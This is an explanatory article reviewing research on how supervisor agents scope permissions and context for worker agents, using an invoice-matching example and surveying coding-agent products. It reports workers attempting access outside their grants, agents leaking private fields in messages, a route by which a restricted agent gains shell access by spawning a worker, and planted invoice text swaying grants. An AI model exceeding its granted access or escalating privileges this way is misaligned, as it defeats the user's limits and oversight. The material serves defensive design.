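The score doesn't measure recall. The nearest substitute is the number of times a worker tried to open something outside its grant. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same workspace precision, but DeepSeek's workers averaged 5.78 such attempts each, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5.5's. Some of DeepSeek's workers may have lacked files they needed, or they may have strayed from their tasks, and the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

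Each supervisor ran the benchmark only once, and Claude Opus 4.8 handled 124 requests that Fable 5 declined. The results are from June 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since.

### What a successful run leaves out

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) suggests that models find tight grants hard to write because their training rarely shows what a worker needed. Records of successful runs show only what the worker used. Suppose Matcher A opens its 20 invoices, their orders and a price list, then returns 20 correct rows. The record doesn't show whether Matcher A needed the price list, or whether a permission it didn't use this time will matter next month.

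*Aletheia* (2026) checks whether a coding agent needs a permission by running the task with every requested permission, repeating it with that one removed, and testing both results. The agent still receives its original instructions and may find a way around the missing permission. Testing ten permissions takes at least eleven runs, and more if the agent's results vary from run to run.

Testing permissions by removing one at a time can still mislead. If a matcher could look up orders through either `read_orders` or a general database tool, it would still succeed if one were removed but fail if both were. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that such choices are common in some systems. In the permission tables that Microsoft publishes for Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 data, about 30% to 33% of tasks had more than one smallest sufficient grant, compared with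 3.2% in Google's tables.

Those tasks have no single set N to use in the formulas. A fairer test is whether the grant covers at least one sufficient set and contains nothing beyond it. When given a list of options, six frontier models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 choices. Choosing from a list seems much easier for models than writing a grant from scratch, though the tasks differ from those in the other tests.

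### Training on written procedures

*From Procedures to Permissions* takes its training examples from Agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. A skill usually describes which tools and files each step involves, so it is evidence of what a worker needs before the worker has done anything. The researchers used it in four steps:

1. A model, GLM-5.2, reads a skill and creates a task, its input files and a step-by-step procedure.
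2. A teacher agent follows the procedure, delegates some of the steps and states which tools and files each worker may use.
3. A judge that hasn't seen the procedure rejects runs with wrong results, breaches of the file limits or other faults. It kept 2,871 of 4,413 runs.
4. The researchers remove the procedure from the examples and train a supervisor on the rest, so the supervisor has to work out the permissions from the task itself.

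They then ran the trained supervisors on ClawArena-Team. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model:

| Training | Tool precision | Workspace precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Full method | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Teacher works without the procedure | 63.6% | 38.3% | 53.5% |
| No filtering by the judge | 57.7% | 30.5% | 49.2% |
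| Chain-of-Agents data (collaboration) | 55.2% | 22.4% | 48.1% |
| ToolMind data (tool use) | 42.3% | 24.1% | 46.5% |

The last two rows best support the researchers' argument. Training on other teams' examples of successful work slightly increased task completion but made the grants looser. The third row shows that the procedure mattered most for choosing files. Without it, the supervisor kept most of the gain in completion but almost none of the gain in workspace precision.

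An even smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, also improved. Its workspace precision rose from 21.7% to 43.9% and its completion rate from 38.8% to 45.0%.

In one example, a supervisor had to decide whether satellite images supported a reported boundary change. The untrained model gave an image analyst the whole image folder and three tools. The trained model gave the analyst two image files, one table of metadata and one reading tool. It completed all five tasks in the scenario, one more than the untrained model.

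After training, the larger Qwen model had higher workspace precision than Fable 5 had in June, although it completed far fewer tasks. Qwen's completion rate rose as its grants narrowed, so missing permissions can't have been common enough to cancel the benefit. But the benchmark doesn't measure recall. The procedures also came from GLM-5.2, so the supervisor learned GLM-5.2's estimates of what each step needs, and nobody checked those estimates by removing permissions and rerunning the tasks.

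### Both errors in one grant

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks that does check for missing permissions. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. A model reads the task and looks at the environment, then lists the files an agent may read, write or run. Programs then test whether an agent can do the work under the model's list and whether an attack succeeds.

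Frontier models often left out permissions that a later step required and, in the same list, granted access to irrelevant or sensitive files. A supervisor that makes both errors can't fix them just by granting more or less access overall. For example, the fourth grant in the first table would give Matcher A an email tool it doesn't need and leave out the orders it does need.

More reasoning time didn't solve the problem. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently, so some kept granting too many permissions and others too few. Yan and colleagues suggest that writing a permission list in one pass works poorly because the model has to find everything the task needs and reject everything else at the same time.

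In their remedy, the model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it would touch. It then checks whether each entry has a basis in the task and whether it is sensitive. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been granting too little access, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

AuthBench tests permissions for one agent, so it doesn't show how well a supervisor divides permissions among several. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites similar evidence from FORTIS, a benchmark that found substantial excess privilege in ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

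### Giving workers the right jobs

Tight permissions help little if the supervisor gives the worker the wrong job. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well supervisors assign jobs, using 400 samples of eight kinds of task, such as downloading sets of files, diagnosing software failures and writing long surveys. The supervisor can't use tools or answer by itself. It gives each worker a role, a model, a set of tools and a context, which is most of a sub-contract but leaves out the budget and output schema.

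GPT-5.4 was the best supervisor, with an average score of 50.5 out of 100, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the weakest, with 25.2. Both are older models. GPT-5.4 scored 83 on mathematics but only 10 on diagnosing software failures. A judging model rated the supervisors lower on combining results than on splitting or assigning the work. The benchmark doesn't measure whether workers had more tools than they needed.

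Gao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 notes drawn from earlier runs. Its score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 for diagnosing failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 for long texts. Removing the notes about what each worker model was good at did the most harm, so a supervisor probably needs information about both its workers and the task. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so they might help less with unfamiliar work.

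Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-EVAL*, also asked whether the supervisor should have delegated at all. Annotators thought that 89 of their 166 office tasks called for workers and that one agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. The annotators wrote an ideal plan for each task, and the researchers compared it with the subtasks the supervisor handed out. Precision is the share of those subtasks that match the plan, and recall is the share of planned subtasks that the supervisor handed out.

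| Supervisor | Didn't delegate when it should have | Delegated when it didn't need to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 29.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.1% | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 46.4% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 52.7% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are newer than the models in SwarmBench, but they still make opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Sol used workers for nearly everything, while Kimi K3 didn't use them for half the tasks that called for them. Even so, Kimi K3 was the only one of eight models whose success, speed and cost all improved with delegation. A low match with the annotators' plan doesn't prove that a sub-contract was bad, because a different division of work might be just as good.

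Good delegation isn't always worth the cost either. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plans, it succeeded about as often as a single agent and took about 13% fewer critical steps, their measure of speed. But their cost index implies that its runs cost more than three times as much on the tasks it solved.

### Fixed roles

A designer can limit the supervisor's choices by writing a few worker roles in advance, each with its own instructions and tools. Several agent products do this. Ding and colleagues compared two sets of roles, again with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The general set had a planner, a read-only explorer and a coder that could make changes. The specialised set had the same planner, four read-only researchers for different subjects and two workers that could make changes.

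With the specialised roles, recall rose from 18.8% to 56.2%, but the supervisor also delegated 57.1% of the tasks that didn't need it, up from 9.0%. Clearer roles seem to make the supervisor delegate more, whether or not the task requires it.

Templates can fix a worker's tools in advance, but they can't easily fix its files, which change from job to job. This limits how much templates help, since the supervisors in ClawArena-Team already chose tools much more precisely than files. For example, a matcher template could always include the two reading tools, but something still has to fill in "invoices 1 to 20". Ordinary code can do that when the split follows a simple rule, such as invoice numbers.

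### A separate model for permissions

A separate model can also set the limits. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) uses a small classifier to predict which permissions a task needs from the user's description of it. The user's role sets an upper limit, and fixed rules prohibit some permissions outright. After about fourteen minutes of training, a version with 355 million parameters predicted permissions as well as a frontier model.

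Making the classifier stricter brought precision to about the designers' target but raised the rate of missing permissions from 21% to 27%. Permission to read the database made up 34% of the remaining excess permissions, weighted by severity, and a larger classifier wouldn't have helped much. Some permissions were too coarse to separate a safe use from a dangerous one. The designers reached their target by leaving one such decision to a fixed rule.

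If a classifier sees only the user's request, an instruction planted in an invoice can't make it grant more. But to write sub-contracts, the classifier would also need a description of each worker's part. If the supervisor writes those descriptions after reading the invoices, the planted text can influence the grants again.

Grants can also be narrower than a list of tools. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes that a request to send $100 to Bob should authorise only that transfer, not the transfer tool in general. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model answers five questions about a proposed call, and fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed. Two of the questions are whether the task needs the tool and whether the arguments fit the user's goal. If the checker tried to email an address copied from an invoice, the call could pass the check on the tool but fail the check on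 the arguments.

### Asking a person

The finance officer could review each permission request, but people approve too many. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many of the requests were harmless.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which clearly went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote their own rules in advance.

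The rule-writers mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. Each of the 35 people in the group faced seven excessive actions. Of these 245 actions, 148 (about 60%) went ahead, 133 of them after a person approved them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. It recommends showing people what an action would do and whether they could undo it, and letting them rule out a whole approach instead of refusing one action at a time.

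Sub-contracts could mean fewer questions for the finance officer, who could review four sub-contracts before the work starts instead of up to 60 tool calls during it. Software could highlight any changes since last month. In such a short list, an email tool in a matcher's contract would be easy to notice.

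## How much context does a worker need?

A person can check a worker's list of tools at a glance, but the context a supervisor sends with it may run to thousands of tokens. Designers disagree about how much of that context a worker needs. Some blame workers' mistakes on seeing too little of what happened before the handoff, and others on seeing too much.

### Cognition's case for sharing everything

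Cognition makes a coding agent called Devin. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Walden Yan, 2025), an essay on its website, describes a hypothetical supervisor that splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two workers. One misreads its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The supervisor then has to combine the two.

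Yan thinks copying the user's request into both handoffs isn't enough, because the supervisor has usually exchanged several messages with the user and called some tools before it splits the task. Any of those details may change what the request means. Yan recommends sharing full traces, meaning everything an agent has read and done.

Even with the supervisor's full trace, workers that run at the same time can't see what the others are doing, so the bird and the background could have different visual styles. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions", and those decisions may conflict. The essay's default is a single agent that does the whole job in sequence, with a second model to compress the history for very long jobs.

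The matchers could make conflicting decisions too. Suppose some invoices include a delivery charge that isn't on the order. Matcher A ignores the charge and reports a match, while Matcher B counts it and reports a mismatch. Both decisions are reasonable, but the checker receives 40 well-formed rows that follow two different rules. Giving the matchers the supervisor's history would prevent this only if delivery charges had already come up.

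### Anthropic's case for a good brief

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published a day after Yan's essay, describes a supervisor that divides a research question among workers, which search in parallel, each in its own context window.

Early versions of Anthropic's system had problems similar to those Yan describes. When the supervisor asked for research on the semiconductor shortage without giving more detail, one worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic responded by improving the briefs rather than giving workers more history. Each worker now gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Course slides from UT Austin present these four parts as a contract and include a budget and a stopping rule under boundaries.

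In the invoice task, the supervisor would write the rule on delivery charges into both matchers' contracts. This works if the supervisor anticipates the problem. Otherwise, the matchers need a way to report the case instead of settling it themselves.

Anthropic reports that its team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but the team may have scored higher because it did more work. In the company's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and teams of agents used about 15 times as many as chats. On a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic also says that teams are a poor fit for work where agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Anthropic and Cognition were partly describing different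 jobs, since Cognition's Devin writes code and Anthropic's workers look things up.

### What the companies recommend now

Cognition now uses teams of agents, with restrictions. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) recommends that only one agent make changes while others advise. The right amount of context depends on the job. Cognition's code reviewer, for example, works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. It starts from the changes alone and looks up whatever else it needs. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe.

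But when one model asks a stronger one for advice, Cognition passes on the full conversation. If the weaker model chose what to share, it might leave out something the stronger one needed.

Cognition also lets one Devin agent supervise others on larger projects. These supervisors tended to write instructions as if their workers had the same information they did, and the instructions were too detailed when the supervisors had little information about the code. Workers didn't pass on discoveries that affected other workers until Cognition did further work on the system.

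Anthropic has become more cautious about teams. Its later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, recommends starting with one agent and reports that teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for the same task. It advises dividing work by the context each part needs rather than by the type of work, so an agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. In one experiment with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Like Cognition, Anthropic makes an exception for agents that check finished work, because they can test a result without knowing how another agent produced it.

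By Anthropic's standard, dividing the invoices between two matchers makes sense, because each invoice can be matched to its order without seeing the other half. Separating the matchers from the checker is harder to justify, since they all work on the same invoices. The plan separates them to keep bank details away from the worker that emails suppliers.

### Ways to set the scope

A supervisor that doesn't want to pass on its full history has at least five other options:

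| Method | What the worker gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written brief | A description of the task and its background | The supervisor leaves something out |
| Selected files | Named records in their original form | The selection misses a file or includes too many |
| Part of the history | Some of the supervisor's messages and tool results | A passage is misleading without what came before it |
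| Summary | A shortened version of the whole history | A detail or limit disappears |
| Fetching on request | A way to search the history or files | The worker doesn't know what to search for |

Many systems offer more than one of these. In *EffGen* (2026), a worker inherits the part of its supervisor's context that concerns its subtask, and the designer decides whether the two share a memory. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a tool for starting workers with a switch for copying the whole conversation.

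The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a similar choice in Anthropic's coding agent. An ordinary worker gets the handoff message and the project's standing instructions but not the conversation, while a "fork" inherits everything. The handbook warns against using a fork as an independent reviewer, because it is a copy of the conversation that produced the work.

*Harness as a Language* (2026) combines two methods. The supervisor copies the user's first message word for word, and the worker gets the earlier history as data that it can search with code. Only the parts that a search returns enter the worker's context. This reduces distraction and cost but does little for privacy, because the worker can still read anything in the history. To protect the bank details, a designer has to remove them from the searchable history too.

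### What Matcher A should see

For Matcher A, a written brief and selected files are enough:

| Information | Include? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices 1–20 and their orders | Yes | Matcher A compares them |
| What "agree" means, including for delivery charges | Yes | Both matchers must use the same rule |
| The row format and supplier codes | Yes | The checker adds up amounts by code |
| The officer's limits, word for word | Yes | Matcher A can plan within them |
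| The fact that another worker has invoices 21–40 | Yes | Matcher A won't look for them |
| Matcher B's invoices, rows and messages | No | They don't affect invoices 1–20 |
| The officer's conversation with the supervisor | No | The contract already contains the rules that matter |
| Suppliers' addresses and past emails | No | Only the checker writes to suppliers |

Matcher A doesn't need the bank details for matching, but they are harder to withhold because they are printed on the invoices. Software could black them out first, so that Matcher A couldn't copy them into a row or a note. But Matcher A then couldn't notice that a supplier's account had changed, so ordinary software would have to compare the account numbers with the company's records.

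### Distraction and cost

Irrelevant text can lower the quality of a model's work even when it fits in the context window. In *MoE-Context* (2026), a model answered 4 of 30 two-part questions when given all the files at once, and 12 when separate lookups each received only one file. The lookups also used more model calls, which may explain some of the gain.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the model retried a task after a failed attempt. When it could see the failed attempt, it repeated the same wrong value in 26 of 30 cases. Hiding the attempt reduced this to five cases, and in all five the model's own note about the failure contained the wrong value. When the researchers hid the notes too, the model never repeated the value. If Matcher B stalls, the supervisor should therefore avoid quoting doubtful amounts to the replacement worker.

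Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, tested when a separate context helps. They gave agents packages of written instructions for parts of a task. The main agent either read a package itself or passed the job to a worker that started with the package and a short input. Workers did no better than the main agent, and sometimes worse, with packages written by people, which rarely stated their inputs and outputs. Workers did better when the packages stated both clearly, especially with smaller models.

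The second set of packages may also have contained more useful instructions, because Piriyakulkij and colleagues produced it from successful runs on the same tasks. When they added descriptions of irrelevant tools to the main agent's context, performance fell less if workers did the jobs.

Workers used more tokens in total in that study, but in *RobotUse* (2026) a single agent doing all the work of a robot-control team in one conversation used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. It succeeded in 40.8% of episodes, compared with 45.0% for the team, a difference of only five episodes out of 120.

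These results can both be right because a model processes its whole context again at every call. Separate contexts save tokens when a worker's many steps would otherwise stay in the supervisor's context, but waste them when each worker needs a lot of the same background. If the supervisor copies a 3,000-token history to Matcher A, which makes 16 model calls, processing that history would use 48,000 tokens of Matcher A's 60,000-token limit. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but it still counts towards a token limit.

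### What agents tell each other

Narrow context also limits how much private data a worker can reveal. Li and colleagues' replay used the test set from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), which has 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work. The typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, and the task needs three of them.

The researchers ran each scenario both with a single agent and with a team made up of a supervisor and a worker. The final answers contained leaks in 43.2% of the single agent's runs and 27.2% of the team's. But when leaks through messages and shared memory are included, the team leaked in over two-thirds of its runs.

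The total is higher for teams partly because of how the researchers counted. A single agent can have all 29 fields in its context without sending a message that counts as a leak, so the experiment is better evidence that supervisors tell workers too much than that teams expose more data overall. Messages leaked data in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks, so attacks weren't the main cause. The models date from 2024, and their leak rates ranged from 28.1% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

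Asking the agents to respect privacy hardly changed what they told each other. In a smaller set of runs without attacks, it reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. A filter that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks were ones where the agents had a legitimate reason to share data.

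### When the brief is all a worker has

In Lan, Chen and colleagues' *SearchSwarm* (2026), a worker's only information about the investigation is its brief. Lan and colleagues found that workers with bare instructions searched aimlessly or looked up facts the supervisor had already confirmed. They therefore require the supervisor to write the brief as if to a new colleague, explaining the subtask, why it matters, what is already known, what is still uncertain and which approaches have failed.

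They tested the system with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 difficult web-search questions:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| No delegation | 47.7 |
| Delegation tool with only a description of its parameters | 50.0 |
| Full system | 57.7 |

The full system also encouraged the supervisor to delegate more often and required workers to cite their sources, and Lan and colleagues didn't hold the number of tokens equal. The 7.7-point gain over the bare tool therefore can't be credited to better briefs alone.

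They then trained a small model on the system's successful runs. On a similar set of 200 questions, it scored 52.0 even with delegation turned off, compared with 43.5 before this training. The training evidently taught it to investigate better on its own, as well as to write briefs.

Summaries can cause repeated work even without a handoff. *Spine* (2026) describes a coding agent that inspected nine files, had its history replaced by a summary, and then went back to files it had already read. The paper also argues against delegating only to keep a context short, particularly if the supervisor then waits for the answer. It proposes that the same agent instead replace the details of a finished subtask with the result and keep the background it still needs.

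### Teams and single agents with equal compute

A team that uses more tokens may win for that reason alone, so several researchers have given teams and single agents equal budgets. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Then

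I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, so an ideal reader of the material would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. This assumes that all the material fits into one agent's context and that the agent can use all of it, which real models often fail to do.

Their experiments compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. With 1,000 tokens for reasoning, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the two were almost level. The single agent was clearly behind only with 100 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning.

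Tran and Kiela then damaged the context given to a small model. When they replaced 70% of the words with random ones, a team that worked step by step overtook the single agent. Adding related but irrelevant sentences only narrowed the single agent's lead, so distraction alone was not enough to make the team better, at least on these questions and without tools.

The type of task seems to matter more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and computing budgets. Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70% worse on planning a sequence of steps in a game. Financial analysis splits easily into separate parts, as invoice matching does. In the planning task, each step depends on earlier ones, and agents had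 to compress that shared background into messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Their team had a supervisor that talked to the customer, a worker that used the database and a policy adviser. With a limit on output tokens based on what the single agent used, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

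But the team's context scope had a flaw, because the supervisor never saw the definitions of the database tools. When it ordered changes to records, the worker carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't repeat the main experiment with it, so the result may reflect this flaw more than the use of a team. In the invoice task, the supervisor should read the definition of `draft_batch` before writing the drafter's contract, even though it isn't allowed to call the tool.

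"Equal compute" also means different things in these studies. Tran and Kiela count only reasoning tokens, while Yang and Shi count all the tokens the agents write. Neither study counts the tokens agents read, although the single agent in Yang and Shi's pilot read 57 tokens for each one it wrote. Leaving these out omits most of the tokens that narrow context could save and most of those that duplicated briefs add.

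### The closest test so far

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing context scope itself, and it counts tokens both read and written. In its system, a supervisor assigns experiments to workers that try to make a program run faster. Each worker starts every attempt with a new conversation. It sees the full task specification, its assignment, its own best version so far and the latest test results, but not the other workers' files or the research history.

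The researchers removed this isolation while keeping the model, the task and the number of tokens the same. After another 100 million tokens, the programs were 5 to 11 processor cycles slower than those from isolated workers. Over a full run of a billion tokens, the gap was 224 cycles, so a short test could easily have missed most of the harm.

Isolation worked here because the supervisor could see all the results and divide the work. When the researchers stopped the supervisor from assigning experiments, workers repeatedly built the same feature. Sharing information doesn't reliably prevent duplication. In a rival system where agents could leave each other notes, two built the same feature even though one had posted a note claiming it.

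The experiment doesn't test Yan's main worry, though. Each worker develops its own complete version of the program, and the system keeps the best one. The workers never have to produce parts that fit together, as the bird and background do, so differences between them do no harm.

### Limits need to travel

Whatever background a supervisor leaves out, it should pass on the user's limits. *Eureka* (2026) includes a short proof that explains why. Suppose two histories h and h′ have the same summary,

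ψ(h) = ψ(h′),

but some action has different consequences in each. An agent that sees only the summary can't tell which history is the real one, so it can't always choose correctly. In one history the officer has approved the batch, and in the other approval is still pending. If both become "batch ready", no amount of reasoning will tell the next agent whether it may pay. The proof concerns results that workers send up to a supervisor, but it applies equally to handoffs in the other direction.

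Most background doesn't have this effect. Matcher A would treat invoice 7 the same way whether the officer asked for the job on Monday or Tuesday. The officer's three rules are also short, at fewer than 100 tokens in total, so repeating them in every contract adds little text and avoids the losses that Sun and colleagues found when agents reworded such limits.

Yan's objection to copying the original request still applies, because the officer might add a limit later. Suppose the officer's fifth message tells the agents not to contact a certain supplier because of a legal dispute. A system that copies only the first message wouldn't pass this limit on to the workers. The supervisor's software should keep a current list of limits and give every worker their exact wording. The checker needs to know that it may not email the supplier, but it doesn't need to know about the dispute.

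### A test that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would change only what the workers see. Researchers would fix the division of work, the worker model, the tools and the total number of tokens, including those the workers read. They would run the same tasks with a brief, a brief plus selected files, a summary, a searchable history and the full history. Every worker would get the user's limits word for word, except in a separate condition that omits them to test the effect.

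Another condition should add irrelevant text as long as the full history. If workers did equally badly with both, the length would be the problem. If they did better with the real history, its content would be worth including despite the length.

The tasks should include some with independent parts, like matching invoices, and some whose parts must fit together, like Yan's game. If Yan is right, workers with short briefs will do worse on the second kind, and if Anthropic is right, good briefs will be enough on the first. The researchers should also count duplicated work, conflicting decisions, broken limits and exposed private fields, because a single success rate could hide all four.

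The finance team could try a small version with five of last month's invoices that include delivery charges. It could give both matchers these invoices, first with a brief and then with the supervisor's full history, and count how often their answers differ.

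## What do current agent products enforce?

A finance team would probably run the invoice job on an existing agent product, so the limits on its workers would depend on what the product's developers had built. Coding agents are the easiest products to examine because most have public source code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reviews the code of eleven of them as of July 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so the paper relies on a circulating snapshot, which may differ from the current version.

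None of the eleven uses a general agent framework such as LangChain or AutoGen to run its agents. Each team wrote its own code for starting workers, and the results have little in common. Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent don't delegate at all, and Pi does so only through an optional extension. These are the nine that can:

| Product | Where a worker's tools come from | Can it start its own workers? | What else it starts with |
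|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Its definition; in coordinator mode, a fixed list of 16 | Yes | The parent's system prompt and copies of some session data |
| Codex (OpenAI) | The parent's tools, then a filter | Yes, with a depth count | All, some or none of the parent's history |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Its definition | Not locally | An isolated tool registry |
| Mistral Vibe | One permitted profile, `explore` | No | The parent's stored permissions, scratchpad and hooks |
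| OpenHands | Its definition | Yes | An empty history |
| Hermes | Tools the parent also has, minus six | Only if the user enables it | An empty history and the parent's credentials |
| OpenCode | Its own rules plus some of the parent's | Only if the user enables it, then without limit | A new session |
| OpenClaw | Settings for its session | Yes | A new session |
| Pi (extension) | Its definition | Yes, without limit | A separate process with an empty history |

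Hermes comes closest to the narrowing rule. It gives a worker only the tools on both the worker's list and the parent's, then removes six more, including those for delegating, questioning the user and writing to long-term memory.

A definition is a short file that sets out a type of worker's instructions and tools. When a worker's tools come from a definition, whoever wrote the file chose them, regardless of what the parent is allowed to do. Gemini CLI's built-in general worker gets every registered tool. Pi runs its built-in tools without asking for approval. Unless the user had added a check, a Pi agent limited to reading files and starting workers could therefore gain shell access by starting a worker whose definition includes a shell.

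### What OpenCode's workers inherit

OpenCode controls its agents with a list of rules that each allow an action, deny it or require the agent to ask first. If several rules match, the last one applies. By default, OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder. A worker has its own rules, to which OpenCode adds only the parent's deny rules and the parent's rules about folders outside the project.

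Let W be everything the worker's own rules allow, D everything the parent's rules deny, and T the parent's tools. Setting aside the rules about outside folders, OpenCode gives the worker

W − D,

while Hermes gives it W ∩ T. The two guarantee the same upper limit only if the parent has a deny rule for everything outside T. For the invoice supervisor, they would differ like this:

| Supervisor's position on a tool | Worker that inherits deny rules | Worker that gets the overlap of tool lists |
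|---|---|---|
| A rule denies it | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| The supervisor lacks it, but no rule denies it | Can use it if its own rules allow | Can't use it |
| The supervisor must ask first | Can use it without asking if its own rules allow | Has the tool, and must ask only if the approval rule also carries over |

The second row matters less in OpenCode than it might seem. OpenCode hides a tool from the model when a rule denies all use of it, so a missing tool is usually the result of a deny rule, which the worker inherits.

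The third row is a bigger problem for the finance officer. If the approval rule for `issue_payment` exists only as an "ask" rule on the supervisor, a worker whose own rules allow payments could pay without approval. The officer's team should put the rule in the general settings, which apply to every agent, and make sure no worker's own rules override it.

Workers also inherit only part of a supervisor's allowlist. If a user writes "deny everything" for the supervisor, followed by exceptions for `read_invoices` and `read_orders`, the worker inherits the denial without the exceptions. The inherited denial blocks everything if it comes after the worker's own rules, but has no effect on anything those rules allow if it comes before them.

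OpenCode's July code also contains a second permission engine, which denies any tool that has no rule. This removes much of the risk in the second row, but a worker with its own allow rule could still proceed without asking where its parent would have had to ask.

### How much history Codex passes on

Codex lets a supervisor start a worker with all of the supervisor's history, only the most recent turns, or none of it. Even with the full history, the worker gets only the user's messages, the standing instructions and the supervisor's final answers, not the supervisor's tool calls or reasoning.

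This gives the worker less than the full trace that Cognition's Walden Yan recommended, because it leaves out what the supervisor looked up or tried. But it preserves the officer's limits word for word, as long as they are still in the supervisor's history. The option for recent turns is riskier, because if the officer stated the approval rule in the first message and the supervisor passes on only the last five turns, the drafter may never receive it.

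Mistral Vibe's workers start with a new history but share the parent's scratchpad for working notes. Private data could leak through this scratchpad, as it did through the shared notes file in the invoice task.

### Budgets and results

Most of the resource limits that Barbaste and colleagues describe apply to each worker separately. Gemini CLI stops its general worker after ten minutes or 20 turns. Hermes allows each worker 50 iterations and runs up to three at once. A Claude Code definition can set a maximum number of turns. Codex sets a token budget for each thread, and each worker runs in its own thread.

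Limits like these don't by themselves cap the whole job. The officer allowed 60 tool calls for the whole job, but four Hermes workers could take 200 iterations in total under the default setting. OpenHands copies each worker's usage figures back to its parent, and Pi's extension adds up what its workers cost. Both help a user understand the bill but don't limit spending.

Few of the products check the form of a worker's result. OpenCode returns the worker's final text between two tags, which mark the start and end of the result but don't verify that it contains 20 rows. Hermes returns a summary. After a run, OpenHands can have a model judge the whole transcript and send the agent back to work if it hasn't reached the goal. This is useful for open-ended tasks but can't guarantee that every field is present.

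Codex has the feature closest to an output schema. One of its tools reads a table and starts a worker for each row, and every worker must return the same JSON structure. The finance team could use this tool to match 40 invoices, with one worker per invoice.

### Limits in code and limits in prompts

The same product can state one limit in a prompt and enforce another in code. Codex reminds a model how many tokens it has left, which the model may ignore, and ends the turn when the budget runs out, which it can't. Other limits depend partly on a model's judgement:

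| Control | Who or what decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Budget reminder in Codex | The working model | The model carries on regardless |
| Risk rating in OpenHands | The working model rates its own action, and software acts on the rating | The model rates a dangerous action as safe |
| Guardian in Codex | A second model reviews actions that would need approval | The reviewer approves a bad action |
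| List of forbidden commands in Hermes | Software compares the command with 12 patterns | A harmful command fits none of them |
| Sandbox in Codex | The operating system | The user turns it off or makes too many folders writable |

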